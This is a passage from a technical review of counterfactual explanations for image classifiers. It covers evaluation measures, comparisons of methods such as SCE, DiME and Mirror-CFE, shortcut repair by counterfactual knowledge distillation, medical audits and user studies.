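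$$\text{DR} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}$$

$R_{\text{true}}$ is how often the classifier follows the stronger feature when features conflict, and $R_{\text{actual}}$ is how often the counterfactuals change that feature. If a classifier follows the background in 80% of conflicts and 40% of the counterfactuals change the background, the rate is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The rate exceeds 1 when a method changes the stronger feature more often than the classifier follows it, and the formula does not penalise this. In 2026, Bender and colleagues replaced the rate with $\exp(-|\ln r|)$, where $r$ is a similar ratio, so that ratios of 0.5 and 2 both score 0.5.

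The other two use a network that describes each image by a list of meaningful attributes. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the lists for the original and the counterfactual,

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{avg}(|\Delta|)}{\max(|\Delta|)}$$

where the average leaves out the largest entry. An edit that changes four attributes by 4, 1, 1 and 0 has a sparsity of 1 − 0.67/4 = 0.83. An edit a hundred times fainter has the same score, so the measure can't distinguish a clear change from one that nobody would notice. The 2026 study uses another formula,

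$$\frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert \Delta \rVert_1 / \lVert \Delta \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

with $n$ for the number of attributes. It gives the same edit 0.59, so sparsity figures from the two papers aren't comparable.

Diversity compares the directions of two counterfactuals for the same photograph:

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$$

If one counterfactual changes only hair colour, by 3, and another changes hair colour by 3 and apparent sex by 4, the cosine between the changes is 9/(3 × 5) = 0.6 and the diversity is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. This formula also does not account for the size of a change. If the second counterfactual changed only apparent sex, the diversity would be 1, however small that change was.

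### ACE, DiME, FastDiME and SCE on six tasks

Bender and colleagues compared their own method, SCE, with three earlier ones. Two tasks used ordinary CelebA faces, and two used faces with a copyright tag that they had planted in a corner so that it was correlated with smiling. The classifier was a standard network, ResNet-18, except in one of the tag tasks, which used a vision transformer. The squares varied in brightness along with their background. In the tissue slides (Camelyon17), all malignant samples came from one hospital and all benign ones from another. Each cell gives the flip rate in percent, followed by the combined yield, calculated from their figures:

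| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 99 → 97 | 100 → 91 | 100 → 78 | 81 → 75 |
| Blond hair | 51 → 41 | 92 → 59 | 75 → 39 | 91 → 89 |
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 34 → 19 | 88.5 → 11 | 57.5 → 9 | 94 → 94 |
| Smile with tag, transformer | 59 → 32 | 90 → 14 | 75 → 8 | 66.5 → 42 |
| Squares | 3.4 → 3 | 31.9 → 9 | 24 → 9 | 100 → 96 |
| Tissue slides | 56.5 → 16 | 93 → 41 | 77.5 → 47 | 53 → 53 |

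For the tagged faces with ResNet-18, DiME flipped 88.5% of labels, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over to the copy. Its combined yield was therefore about 11% (0.885 × 0.124), compared with 94% for SCE. On the tissue slides, DiME had a flip rate of 93% and a combined yield of about 41%. All of SCE's flips carried over, so its flip rate and combined yield were both 53%. DiME would rank first or joint first on four of the six tasks by flip rate, but it ranks first on none by combined yield.

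SCE had the highest yield on five tasks but the lowest on plain smiles, the task researchers use most often. The paper reports that SCE also had the best non-adversarial rate on five tasks, but its table shows ACE ahead on two. On one of these, squares, ACE's perfect rate is based on only the few images whose predicted class changed.

The dominant-feature rate separated the methods most clearly on squares, where the classifier relied mainly on the background. DiME scored 0%, FastDiME 7%, ACE 37% and SCE 104%. DiME flipped nearly a third of the labels on this task, so it must have flipped them without changing the feature that mattered most. SCE had the highest diversity on every task, between 23% and 96%. On the tagged faces, no other method's diversity exceeded 2%. SCE scored better than ACE on sparsity in four tasks and worse in two.

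Bender and colleagues designed both SCE and these measures, and each measure corresponds to a part of the method. SCE restores unchanged regions, which raises sparsity, and it forbids repeated changes, which raises diversity. More importantly, its search follows the gradients of a network distilled from the classifier, while the non-adversarial rate tests the results on another network distilled from the same classifier. This gives SCE an advantage over the other methods. Without its distilled network, SCE flipped too few labels to show how large that advantage is. Bender and colleagues' remaining evidence is that SCE also had the highest gain, their measure of how useful the pictures are for repairing the classifiers.

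The same group's 2026 study reversed one of the results, with DiME having a higher yield than SCE on tissue slides. Bender and colleagues ran each of these two methods only once, however. DiDAE, which they ran four times, had a standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points on the same slides, so the order of DiME and SCE remains unsettled. Diversity varied even more between runs. On squares, SCE's diversity averaged 73% over four runs, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points, which is what three runs at about 98% and one at zero would produce.

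They acknowledge that their new measures are also biased. On CelebA, the measures of diversity and sparsity favour DiDAE because they use a network trained on the same annotations as DiDAE's dictionary.

### What fidelity requires

A counterfactual that fails to flip the copy's decision still flips the decision of the classifier in use. If an accident in the particular weights a hospital runs can change a diagnosis, a security auditor would want to know about it. A researcher who discards such flips describes only what this classifier has in common with its copies.

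The argument for the test is that viewers would otherwise misread the picture. Suppose a counterfactual adds a faint smile along with a pattern that only this network responds to. The viewer sees the smile and thinks it caused the whole change in the prediction. If the prediction also flips in the copy, the smile is a more plausible cause. This is a good argument for separating the two kinds of flip, but not for ignoring those that don't occur in the copy.

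A counterfactual can also fail the test without being an adversarial example, because the copy's decision boundary will be slightly displaced from the original's. If the original classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.51, the image may fall just short of the copy's boundary, even if it shows a genuine mouth movement. The test therefore favours methods that go well past the boundary over those that find the smallest change. Continuing the edit a little further would help to distinguish a near miss from an adversarial example.

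Success does not prove fidelity either. Bender and colleagues concede that a universal adversarial pattern, one that fools every network trained on the same data, would pass. If it also fooled the network that judges attributes, it could score well on sparsity and diversity too. They count SCE's painted masks, mentioned in the previous section, among such edits.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, split the classifier's internal features into causal and spurious ones and penalise edits that change the spurious ones. They accept that the classifier may use the spurious features, but argue that changing them rarely gives a meaningful or actionable explanation. In their example, changing a traffic sign's content is more informative than changing its shape.

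Requiring a counterfactual to leave spurious features unchanged is appropriate for showing how two classes differ in the world, but not for finding a classifier's faults. If a driving system recognises a stop sign only by its outline, its developer needs a counterfactual that changes the outline. A method that preserves spurious features would hide the problem.

### Comparing a picture with the classifier's own features

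A more direct approach starts inside the classifier. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, define faithfulness as consistency with what the classifier has learned, by which they mean its features and its decision boundaries. Their method, Mirror-CFE, takes the features $z$ that reach the classifier's last layer, where the boundary between two classes is flat, and reflects them in that boundary as if in a mirror. If $w$ and $b$ are the differences between the two classes' weights and biases, the path to the reflection is

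$$z_k = z - 2k\,\frac{w^{T}z + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

At $k = 0.5$ the point lies on the boundary, and at $k = 1$ it is on the other side, at the same distance from the boundary as the original. (The paper's formula omits one division by the length of $w$.) A generator $G$ then turns $z_k$ into an image.

Since the method calculates the intended features $z_k$ before it generates the image $G(z_k)$, one can check whether the image has them. One measure of fidelity is the distance between $z_k$ and $F(G(z_k))$, where $F$ is the part of the classifier that computes features. The other is the difference between the intended probability and the classifier's probability for the finished image. If a picture should be a 9 with probability 0.70 and gets 0.68, the difference is 0.02. This difference averaged 0.014 for handwritten digits, 0.024 for clothing and 0.015 for blood cells.

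These figures cover only Mirror-CFE, because the methods it was compared with have no intended features to measure against. They are low partly because training penalises the same feature distance. An adversarial example could also score perfectly, because a faint pattern can produce the intended features as well as a visible change can. Chowdhury and colleagues judged their own pictures made just past the boundary to be adversarial for most of the clothing and for the blood cells.

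Another proposed test for such cases, denoised validity, blurs the counterfactual to destroy faint patterns and runs the classifier again. On images of digits, PGD, a standard attack algorithm, flipped every label before blurring and 74% afterwards. But on blood cells the attack kept 99% of its flips, and so did Mirror-CFE just past the decision boundary, where the example in the paper looked adversarial. A large drop after blurring is therefore a bad sign, but a method can score well even when its counterfactuals look adversarial.

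### When closeness costs flips

The same experiments show why closeness and flip rate have to appear together. These are the results for digits, with lower values better in the first three columns:

| Method | L1 | LPIPS | FID | Flip rate | After blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1.96 | 2% | 15% |
| CEM | 0.32 | 0.06 | 2.71 | 3% | 16% |
| C3LT | 0.17 | 0.25 | 8.95 | 100% | 79% |
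| ExpGAN | 0.25 | 0.31 | 26.22 | 100% | 61% |
| Mirror-CFE, just past the boundary | 0.16 | 0.17 | 3.25 | 100% | 99% |
| Mirror-CFE, full reflection | 0.26 | 0.33 | 3.20 | 100% | 99% |

REVISE has the best L1 and FID, and CEM the best LPIPS, but their flip rates were only 2% and 3%, meaning that almost none of their pictures changed the label. Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that the good scores come from adversarial examples. With so few flips, a simpler explanation is that many of the pictures had barely changed. The researchers also found that methods with higher flip rates generally had larger distances from the original.

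ACE shows the same trade-off within a single method. For horses and zebras, Luu and colleagues report that the L1 version flipped 47% of labels with an average similarity to the original of 0.915, where 1 means identical features, and the L2 version flipped 81% with an average similarity of 0.904. The other two pairs of ImageNet classes followed the same pattern. Just past the boundary, Mirror-CFE flipped every label while keeping distances small, which suggests that the trade-off isn't equally steep for every method.

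Sparse edits can also fail to flip the label when nothing has gone wrong. If a classifier gives equal weight to hair colour and apparent sex, an edit that changes only the hair colour leaves apparent sex supporting the old label. Bender and colleagues describe the outcome as close to a coin toss. A failed flip is informative here because it shows that changing hair colour alone wasn't enough.

### A minimum set of measures

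A paper that proposes a method, or an audit that relies on one, should report at least the following:

- The flip rate over all attempted photographs, with the number of attempts for each and the probability that counts as a flip.
- The share of attempts that also flip a distilled copy, and how often the copy agrees with the classifier on unedited photographs.
- L1 or LPIPS for the successful flips only, and the number of attributes changed, with the name of the network that judged them.
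- The sFID, with the value for unedited photographs as a baseline.
- Diversity, if the method claims to give several explanations, with a minimum size below which a change doesn't count.
- The spread of all these figures over several training runs.
- A random sample of the pictures, including the failures.

The 2026 study by Bender and colleagues includes such a sample, showing every attempt by every method on sixteen randomly drawn faces. The images show whether a method changed someone's hair or painted a mask over the face, which the flip rate and the non-adversarial rate don't measure.

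## From a changed image to a claim about the classifier

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a woman "blond", and a counterfactual search returns a picture that it labels "not blond". Her hair is darker, but her jaw is also heavier and her make-up is gone. The picture counts towards the flip rate and may also flip the label given by a distilled copy of the classifier, but the change in label has two possible explanations. The classifier may treat a masculine face as evidence against "blond". Or it may respond only to the hair, and the generator may have changed the face too because most blond people in its training photographs are women.

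When SCE removed the label "blond" by altering masculine or feminine features, Bender and colleagues concluded that the classifier had learned a shortcut. But such a change can also come from the method used to generate the counterfactual. In their 2026 study, they explain that methods that move every image in a single direction often change hair colour and gender together, because the two are correlated in the data.

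### Separating the classifier from the generator

The most direct check is to edit the hair and the face separately and run the classifier on each result. Here are invented scores for two classifiers, where a positive score means "blond":

| Picture | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Darker hair only | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| More masculine face only | 0.8 | 2.0 |
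| Both changes | −0.7 | −0.7 |

Classifier A uses the hair and the face, and classifier B uses only the hair. The first and last rows, which show the original and the finished counterfactual, are identical for the two classifiers, so someone who has just those two images can't tell the classifiers apart. The scores in the middle rows differ. An auditor who sees only the labels might wrongly conclude that classifier A ignores the face, because changing only the face leaves both classifiers at "blond".

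The two effects may not add up as neatly as they do in the table. Editing the face might have no effect on a classifier's output when the hair is clearly blond, but change it when the hair is light brown. The face edit is therefore worth testing at more than one hair colour.

The picture with only the face changed is the hardest to make because it shows a blond man, and the generator was trained on few pictures of blond men. It may darken the hair slightly as it makes the face more masculine, and the third row would then partly measure the effect of the hair. An auditor can copy the original hair back into the edited picture or recolour the hair with ordinary photo software. A visible seam might also affect the score, so she should paste the hair into a picture with the original face as well, to measure the seam's effect.

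Testing a classifier on real photographs requires no generator. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a hair-colour classifier on CelebA photographs in which hair colour and sex nearly always went together. It labelled 80.3% of the test photographs correctly, but only 38.2% of those in its worst group. That figure corresponds to 63 of the 165 photographs in the smallest group, presumably the blond men. The classifier evidently responds to something that distinguishes blond men from blond women. But real men and women also differ in hair length, clothing and make-up, so this comparison can't identify the feature as precisely as a controlled edit can.

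A second generator helps if it was trained on different photographs. Most of the blond people in CelebA are women, so agreement between two diffusion models trained on it would prove little. A generator trained on a set with equal numbers of blond men and women is less likely to change the face along with the hair.

The auditor can also keep the generator and replace the classifier with one known not to use the feature. Singla and colleagues did this for smiles when they compared a classifier trained on biased photographs with one trained on balanced ones. The control shows how often the generator changes the feature even when the classifier doesn't use it. The control has to be reasonably good at classifying the same thing, because with a control that ignores hair, the search would change the image in other ways.

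One photograph is too few for such a comparison. Suppose the face becomes more masculine in 40 of 100 counterfactuals for the classifier under test and in 10 of 100 for the control. If the two sets of photographs are independent samples, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 19 to 41. With 4 of 10 and 1 of 10, the difference is the same but the interval includes zero. The count should cover every photograph the auditor tried, since picking only striking examples would inflate it.

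Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, made counterfactuals for a hair-colour classifier before and after repairing it by retraining. In their examples, the counterfactuals added or removed make-up before the repair and changed hair colour after it. The repair altered the classifier but not the diffusion model, so the generator's biases can't easily explain the difference. However, these are a few selected pictures, and a count over the whole test set would be more convincing.

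### Causes in the classifier and causes in the world

If editing a face to look more masculine lowers the classifier's score for "blond", then the edit caused the change in the score. This is a causal claim about the classifier, and it can be true even though a heavier jaw doesn't darken a person's hair. Readers can easily mistake it for a claim about causes in the world, particularly in medicine, where a classifier may respond to something that looks like a cause of disease.

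Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the first kind of claim for a whole set of images. For a concept $C$, such as a masculine face, that is either present (1) or absent (0), the effect on the classifier's output $f(I)$ is

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\bigr]$$

The expression $do(C=1)$ means that someone sets the concept to 1 in every image, instead of selecting the images that already have it.

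Suppose 40% of the women and 5% of the men in a collection are blond, and a classifier that uses only hair color gives blond people a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. Its average output is then 0.42 for the women and 0.14 for the men. Anyone who compared these averages would think that a masculine face lowers the output by 0.28. But if someone could change every face and leave the hair alone, the output would stay the same, so the causal concept effect of a masculine face is zero.

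Only synthetic datasets include both versions of each image, so for other images Goyal, Feder and colleagues generate them with a variational autoencoder. Their estimate therefore depends on whether the autoencoder can change the concept without changing anything else, the same difficulty as with a single photograph. An average can also hide effects that cancel out. If a beard raises the score in half of the photographs and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the average effect is zero, even though the beard changes the score in every photograph.

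The necessity and sufficiency that Alipour and colleagues computed are also causal quantities, so it matters what an edit is allowed to change besides its target. Ageing causes baldness, so an edit that makes a man older may reasonably remove some of his hair, and the change in the score is then the total effect of age. Baldness doesn't cause ageing, so there is no causal reason for an edit that removes his hair to add wrinkles, even though the two occur together. Treating attributes as independent is a simplification, as it was with the loan applicant's income and savings, but it is usually the right one for testing what a classifier responds to.

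Causally guided steering, Qiao and colleagues' method, penalises changes to spurious features, so it should leave the face unchanged whether or not the classifier responds to faces. Someone looking for shortcuts could still use it by running the search with and without the penalty. If the hair changes much less on the way to "not blond" when the face can change too, the classifier probably uses the face.

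### Audits of medical classifiers

In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) examined five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from similar-looking skin lesions. They generated counterfactual versions of skin photographs for each classifier and asked dermatologists to identify the medically meaningful differences. The classifiers responded to the pattern of pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also use, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which should not affect the diagnosis.

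The physicians could name changes that an engineer might have described only as "darker" or "rougher". They could also confirm from medical knowledge that pigment patterns are relevant to melanoma, but not that a given classifier uses them, because a generator trained on skin photographs could alter pigment and skin texture together. Colour balance is easier to test without a generator, because an auditor can shift the colours of unedited photographs, as a different camera or lamp would, and record how the classifier's output changes.

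In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers for eight tasks on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and photographs of the outside of the eye. They then trained StylEx generators for these classifiers and extracted the attributes that most affected each classifier's output. They changed one attribute at a time and showed the resulting pictures to a panel of experts from several disciplines, who proposed explanations.

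Many of the attributes were known clinical signs, such as types of cataract or an enlarged heart. Doctors had established these signs without the method, so they serve as a check on it. Other attributes had little to do with the body. Underexposed X-rays made one classifier more likely to predict an abnormality, and eye make-up made another more likely to predict low haemoglobin. Women have lower haemoglobin than men on average and tend to wear more eye make-up, which would explain the association even if make-up doesn't affect the blood. Some attributes were new, including differences between the retinas of men and women.

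Lang and colleagues rightly present these attributes as hypotheses and state that their method isn't designed to establish causes. The edits show how the classifier responds to generated pictures, which is fairly good evidence about the classifier. Finding out whether male and female retinas really differ in the way the pictures suggest would require measurements on real retinas, preferably from patients who were not in the training data.

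The classifier in the 2025 study by Bender and colleagues sorts ovarian follicles into "primordial" and "growing", for a test of whether chemicals damage the ovaries of rats' offspring. The correct criterion is the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. Of the 1,507 images, 776 show small primordial follicles and 459 show large growing ones, so a rule based on size alone would be right 82% of the time. The researchers knew this from a preliminary analysis of the data, before they generated any counterfactuals. In their examples, the counterfactuals at first changed the size of the follicle and, after a repair, changed the cells inside it.

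The counts show that the classifier could have used size as a shortcut, but not that it did. The counterfactuals suggest that it did, and the counts make it less likely that the change in size was an accident of the search.

### Repair by counterfactual knowledge distillation

Bender and colleagues carried out these repairs with a procedure called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which they first published in 2023. It turns counterfactuals into training data:

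1. Generate a counterfactual for each training image.
2. Show the original and the counterfactual to a teacher, who decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, call the picture a false counterfactual, give it the original image's label and add it to the training data.
4. Retrain the classifier.
5. Generate counterfactuals for the validation images with the new classifier, and record the share that the teacher accepts. This share is the feedback accuracy.
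6. Repeat if necessary, and keep the version with the highest feedback accuracy.

Suppose the search gives a blond woman a masculine face but leaves her hair blond, and the classifier changes its label to "not blond". The teacher sees that the hair is still blond and rejects the change. The picture goes into the training data with the label "blond", adding a blond man to a collection that had very few. After enough such pictures, a masculine face no longer predicts "not blond".

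A "false" counterfactual is wrong about hair, but it may still be a faithful explanation of the classifier, and it is the kind that exposes a shortcut. The picture at the beginning of this section has both darker hair and a heavier jaw. The teacher would see the darker hair and accept the picture as a true counterfactual, so CFKD would gain no information about the face. Edits that change two attributes at once can therefore hide a shortcut from the teacher as well as from the auditor.

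The 2025 study describes adding true counterfactuals to the training data with the new label, but its pseudocode adds only the false ones. Delzer and Bender also discard true counterfactuals, because these mostly fall into groups that are already large, such as dark-haired men, and would reinforce the imbalance.

In most of the experiments, the teacher was an "oracle", a network trained on data without the shortcut. One experiment on the synthetic squares compared the oracle with other teachers. The classifier improved most with the oracle, but it also improved when a person clicked to keep or discard each picture, and when a program checked whether most of the change fell inside a mask of the relevant area. When the teacher decided at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance, so the improvement came from the teacher's judgments and not simply from having more pictures.

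### Gain, and how much it depends on the explainer

Gain is the share of a classifier's errors that a repair removes:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}$$

Going from 80% to 90% accuracy is a gain of 50%, and so is going from 98% to 99%. A negative gain means the repair made the classifier worse. Accuracy must be measured on test data in which the shortcut doesn't work, or averaged over groups. One classifier of squares was right on 97.5% of its validation images, which contained the same shortcut as its training data. Its average group accuracy, which gives equal weight to each combination of class and shortcut, was 51.1% on the test images, about the same as guessing.

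The 2025 papers on SCE and on CFKD both tried four explainers in the same loop. The CFKD paper reports accuracies, from which the gains below follow. All figures are percentages:

| Explainer | Squares: SCE paper | Squares: CFKD paper | Tagged smiles: SCE paper | Tagged smiles: CFKD paper | Tissue slides: SCE paper | Tissue slides: CFKD paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0 | 0 | 38 | 58 | 7 | 0 |
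| DiME | 9 | 0 | 3 | 22 | −4 | −15 |
| FastDiME | −3 | 76 | 8 | 19 | 16 | −10 |
| SCE | 93 | 89 | 70 | 58 | 22 | 52 |

SCE comes first in every column, although ACE nearly ties with it on tagged smiles in the CFKD paper. When Bender and colleagues replaced the usual network with a vision transformer, gains on tagged smiles were smaller, at 31% for SCE, 16% for ACE and about zero for the other two.

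The other explainers' results are much less stable. FastDiME made the squares classifier slightly worse in one paper and removed 76% of its errors in the other. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* reports a third figure, 8.8%. Some of these differences have ordinary causes. For example, every malignant sample in the SCE paper's tissue slides came from the same hospital, while the CFKD paper included a few exceptions. But the CFKD and DiDAE papers give the same starting accuracy for squares and the same result for SCE, so the difference between 76% and 8.8% needs another explanation. Until someone repeats these runs, a single gain for FastDiME is weak evidence about the method.

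SCE's gain on squares fell only from 93.4% to 89.9% without the locks that force its counterfactuals to differ. It fell to 68.7% without the steps that restore unchanged regions, to 32.8% without the diffusion model, and to zero without the smoothed surrogate. Squares contain one dominant shortcut, so varied counterfactuals may matter more for a classifier with several.

More flips do not reliably produce more gain. In the DiDAE paper's test on blond hair, SCE flipped both the classifier and its copy more than twice as often as DiDAE and more than four times as often as DiME, but the gains were close, at 23.4% for SCE, 20.4% for DiDAE and 18.3% for DiME. FastDiME had a gain of −5.6%. In CFKD, flipping the label by darkening the hair adds nothing to the training data, however convincing the picture is, so a method with fewer flips can still supply enough useful ones.

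### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other ways of removing a shortcut. Group DRO gives more weight in training to the groups with the largest errors, and deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits the last layer on a small balanced set. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC estimate which direction in the classifier's internal features represents the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises the classifier for responding to it.

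Apart from the follicles, each data set had 1,000 images for training and validation. In the symmetric versions, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of images. In the asymmetric versions, it was almost constant in one class and evenly split in the other. The table gives average group accuracies for CFKD, with the gains calculated from them:

| Data set | Before | After CFKD | Gain | Best gain of another method |
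|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 89% | 58% (RR-ClArC) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 73% | 76% (RR-ClArC) |
| Tagged smiles, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 58% | 36% (RR-ClArC) |
| Tagged smiles, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 67% | 52% (RR-ClArC) |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 23% | 7% (RR-ClArC) |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 46% | 10% (RR-ClArC) |
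| Tissue slides, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 52% | 58% (RR-ClArC) |
| Tissue slides, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 0% | 26% (DFR) |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 41% | 37% (DFR) |

CFKD was best in six of the nine settings, and its lead was largest for blond hair, where the other methods barely helped. It failed on the asymmetric tissue slides. Accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2% while average accuracy stayed the same, so a hospital that looked only at the average would have missed the decline.

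The improvement is also incomplete where CFKD performed best. After the repair, the symmetric blond-hair classifier's accuracy in its worst group rose from 38.2% to only 52.1%.

The study is not an independent replication. Both of its authors also worked on the 2025 CFKD paper, and CFKD's final accuracies are identical to the decimal in the five settings the papers share. Other numbers changed. The follicle classifier started at 65.9% in the first paper and 72.5% in the second, which lowers CFKD's gain from 53% to 41%. DFR's result on follicles rose from 73.3% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. The follicle test set has only about 150 images, so one more correct answer in a small group can move the average by a percentage point or two. It is therefore uncertain which of the two methods does better on follicles.

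The comparison also disadvantaged the other methods in some ways. DFR works best with images that the classifier hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender gave it training images, most of which the classifier already labelled correctly, so there was little left to correct. They acknowledge this, and wanted every method to use the same data. For most data sets, they chose the other methods' settings using validation sets with only two images in each rare group. The follicle validation set was small too, and the version of P-ClArC they selected scored 76.6% on the follicle test set, where another version would have scored 81.1%.

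Bender and colleagues stress that CFKD received no group labels, while the competing methods received perfect ones. But CFKD used an oracle trained on data without the shortcut, and the competing methods were not given that data. In practice, an expert would replace the oracle. How realistic this is depends on the task, since almost anyone can judge whether hair is blond but few people can judge a slide of breast tissue.

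Group labels are hard to get too. Delzer and Bender tried clustering heat maps to obtain them, but got usable labels in only five of the nine settings. For blond hair, the clusters often reflected the background colour rather than the person's sex. CFKD can also work when a group is empty, because it creates the missing images, whereas the other four methods need at least some examples. It needed the most computation of the five, and the number of counterfactuals could become impractically large with many classes.

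### Whether a gain confirms the explanation

A successful repair is good evidence on the question about the blond woman, because it is tested on real photographs. If training on pictures of blond people with masculine faces corrects the classifier's errors on real blond men, the classifier had presumably been using the face. However, some of the improvement can have other causes.

Bender and colleagues also found improvements from CFKD when the planted shortcut had no correlation with the label. They infer that CFKD removed other, unplanted shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the oracle had learned from additional data, and its judgments could pass some of that knowledge on to the classifier.

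Training on more varied pictures can also help by itself. As a control, Bender and colleagues altered training images with the same diffusion model but without reference to the classifier. For tagged smiles, this raised average group accuracy from 51.3% to 63.1%, a gain of 24% compared with CFKD's 58%. The gain was 8% for squares and zero for the other three data sets. CFKD's gain on tagged smiles therefore overstates what the explanations contributed.

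A failed repair doesn't prove the explanation wrong either. CFKD didn't close the asymmetric tissue classifier's large gap between hospitals, perhaps because the counterfactuals were poor or because Delzer and Bender retrained only the last layer. To test whether a gain comes from a particular feature, a developer can retrain once with the false counterfactuals that change that feature and once with an equal number that change something else, then compare accuracy on the affected group.

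### One decision per direction

Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals per image, so a human teacher would have had to judge up to 4,000 pictures for each data set of 1,000 images. DiDAE reduces this work by having the teacher judge directions of change instead of individual pictures. If a direction consistently makes faces more masculine, the teacher marks it once as irrelevant to hair colour, and the decision applies to every picture made with it, even for other classifiers.

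With this approach, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* reports gains of 82.6% on squares with directions derived from labelled attributes and 75.7% with directions found without labels, compared with 88.8% for SCE. DiDAE also repaired simple linear classifiers built on foundation models. For these classifiers, its gain on blond hair was 38.5%, compared with 31.5% for ACE. On squares, it gained 70% to 74%, while DiME, ACE and FastDiME gained nothing.

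A single decision about a direction is safe only if the direction changes the same thing in every picture. If it darkens the hair in some pictures and alters only the face in others, the decision will be wrong for some of them, and CFKD will train the classifier on wrong labels. The teacher should therefore look at a sample of pictures from each direction before deciding.

The classifier of freight and passenger cars, whose "tracks" direction produced a view down an empty railway line, is an example with ordinary photographs. Bender and colleagues also found that it responded to graffiti. Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding. After one round of CFKD on the tracks direction, average group accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is a 21.6% reduction in error, but an increase in accuracy of less than one percentage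 point.

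## What people learn from counterfactual images

In a repair loop, the teacher only has to judge whether a picture shows the right change, but an explanation should also teach the viewer something about the classifier. Researchers have tested this in three ways. Some check whether people can see what changed between two pictures, others whether people can say which features the classifier uses, and a few whether people get better at a task, such as telling two species of bird apart.

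Good results on one of these tests don't guarantee good results on another. A viewer may notice that the lipstick has disappeared from a face without knowing whether the classifier responds to lipstick. She may also learn from counterfactuals how to identify birds without learning anything about the classifier, because the pictures also show real differences between the species.

### Seeing what changed

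The user study in *Explaining in Style* tested whether people recognise the attributes that StylEx finds. Participants watched four short animations, each changing one attribute of a picture. The two on the left changed the same attribute, and participants had to pick the one on the right that matched them. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With StylEx's top six attributes, people chose correctly 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier. With attributes chosen by Wu and colleagues' method, the figure was 91% for leaves but only 65% for cats and dogs.

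Other participants used one to four words to describe what they saw changing. Everyone used "glasses" for the age classifier's top attribute, and all but one of StylEx's attributes had at least one word that every participant used. This was true of fewer than half of the attributes from Wu and colleagues' method. The paper's account of the study doesn't state how many people took part.

Neither task depended on how the classifier responded to the pictures, so people could easily recognise a change that had little effect on the classifier's output. They recognised the leaf attributes from Wu and colleagues' method almost as reliably as StylEx's, although changing them had flipped far fewer labels.

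### Saying what the classifier uses

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, tested whether counterfactuals help people find a classifier's biases, and whether an explanation is any better than looking at pictures alongside the classifier's scores. Twitter users, for example, discovered without any explanation method that the site's image-cropping algorithm favoured white people.

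The researchers generated pictures of two invented animals made of eight blocks. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards along its spine, and a Stretchy has them moved outwards. The two are equally likely in a narrow range of leg positions, where colour gives a further clue because Stretchies tend to be red and Peekies blue. Stretchies also tend to have rounder blocks, but only when the legs already make the answer clear. The background colour and the animal's posture are unrelated to the class.

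Because a program draws the animals, Sixt and colleagues could change one attribute at a time and measure how the classifier responded. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of labels, and changing the colour flipped 7.1%. Block shape and bending flipped similar shares (3.9% and 3.6%), but rounder blocks tended to push the score in one direction, whereas bending moved it either way at random.

The 240 participants, all with an academic degree, watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. Each then saw one of three displays:

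- A grid of 50 unedited pictures in five columns, sorted by the classifier's score from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". This was the baseline.
- A grid of the same size in which each row showed one animal changing from Peeky to Stretchy. These were counterfactuals from an invertible network.
- Example pictures with highlighted regions, for "concepts" that a program had found inside the classifier.

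Participants then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. Sixt and colleagues analysed 192 of them, 62 with counterfactuals, 71 with the baseline grid and 59 with concepts. The shares of correct answers were:

| Attribute | Relevant | Counterfactuals | Sorted grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | Yes | 100% | 85.9% |
| Colour of the animal | Yes | 82.3% | 59.2% |
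| Shape of the blocks | Yes | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background colour | No | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Rotation and bending | No | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

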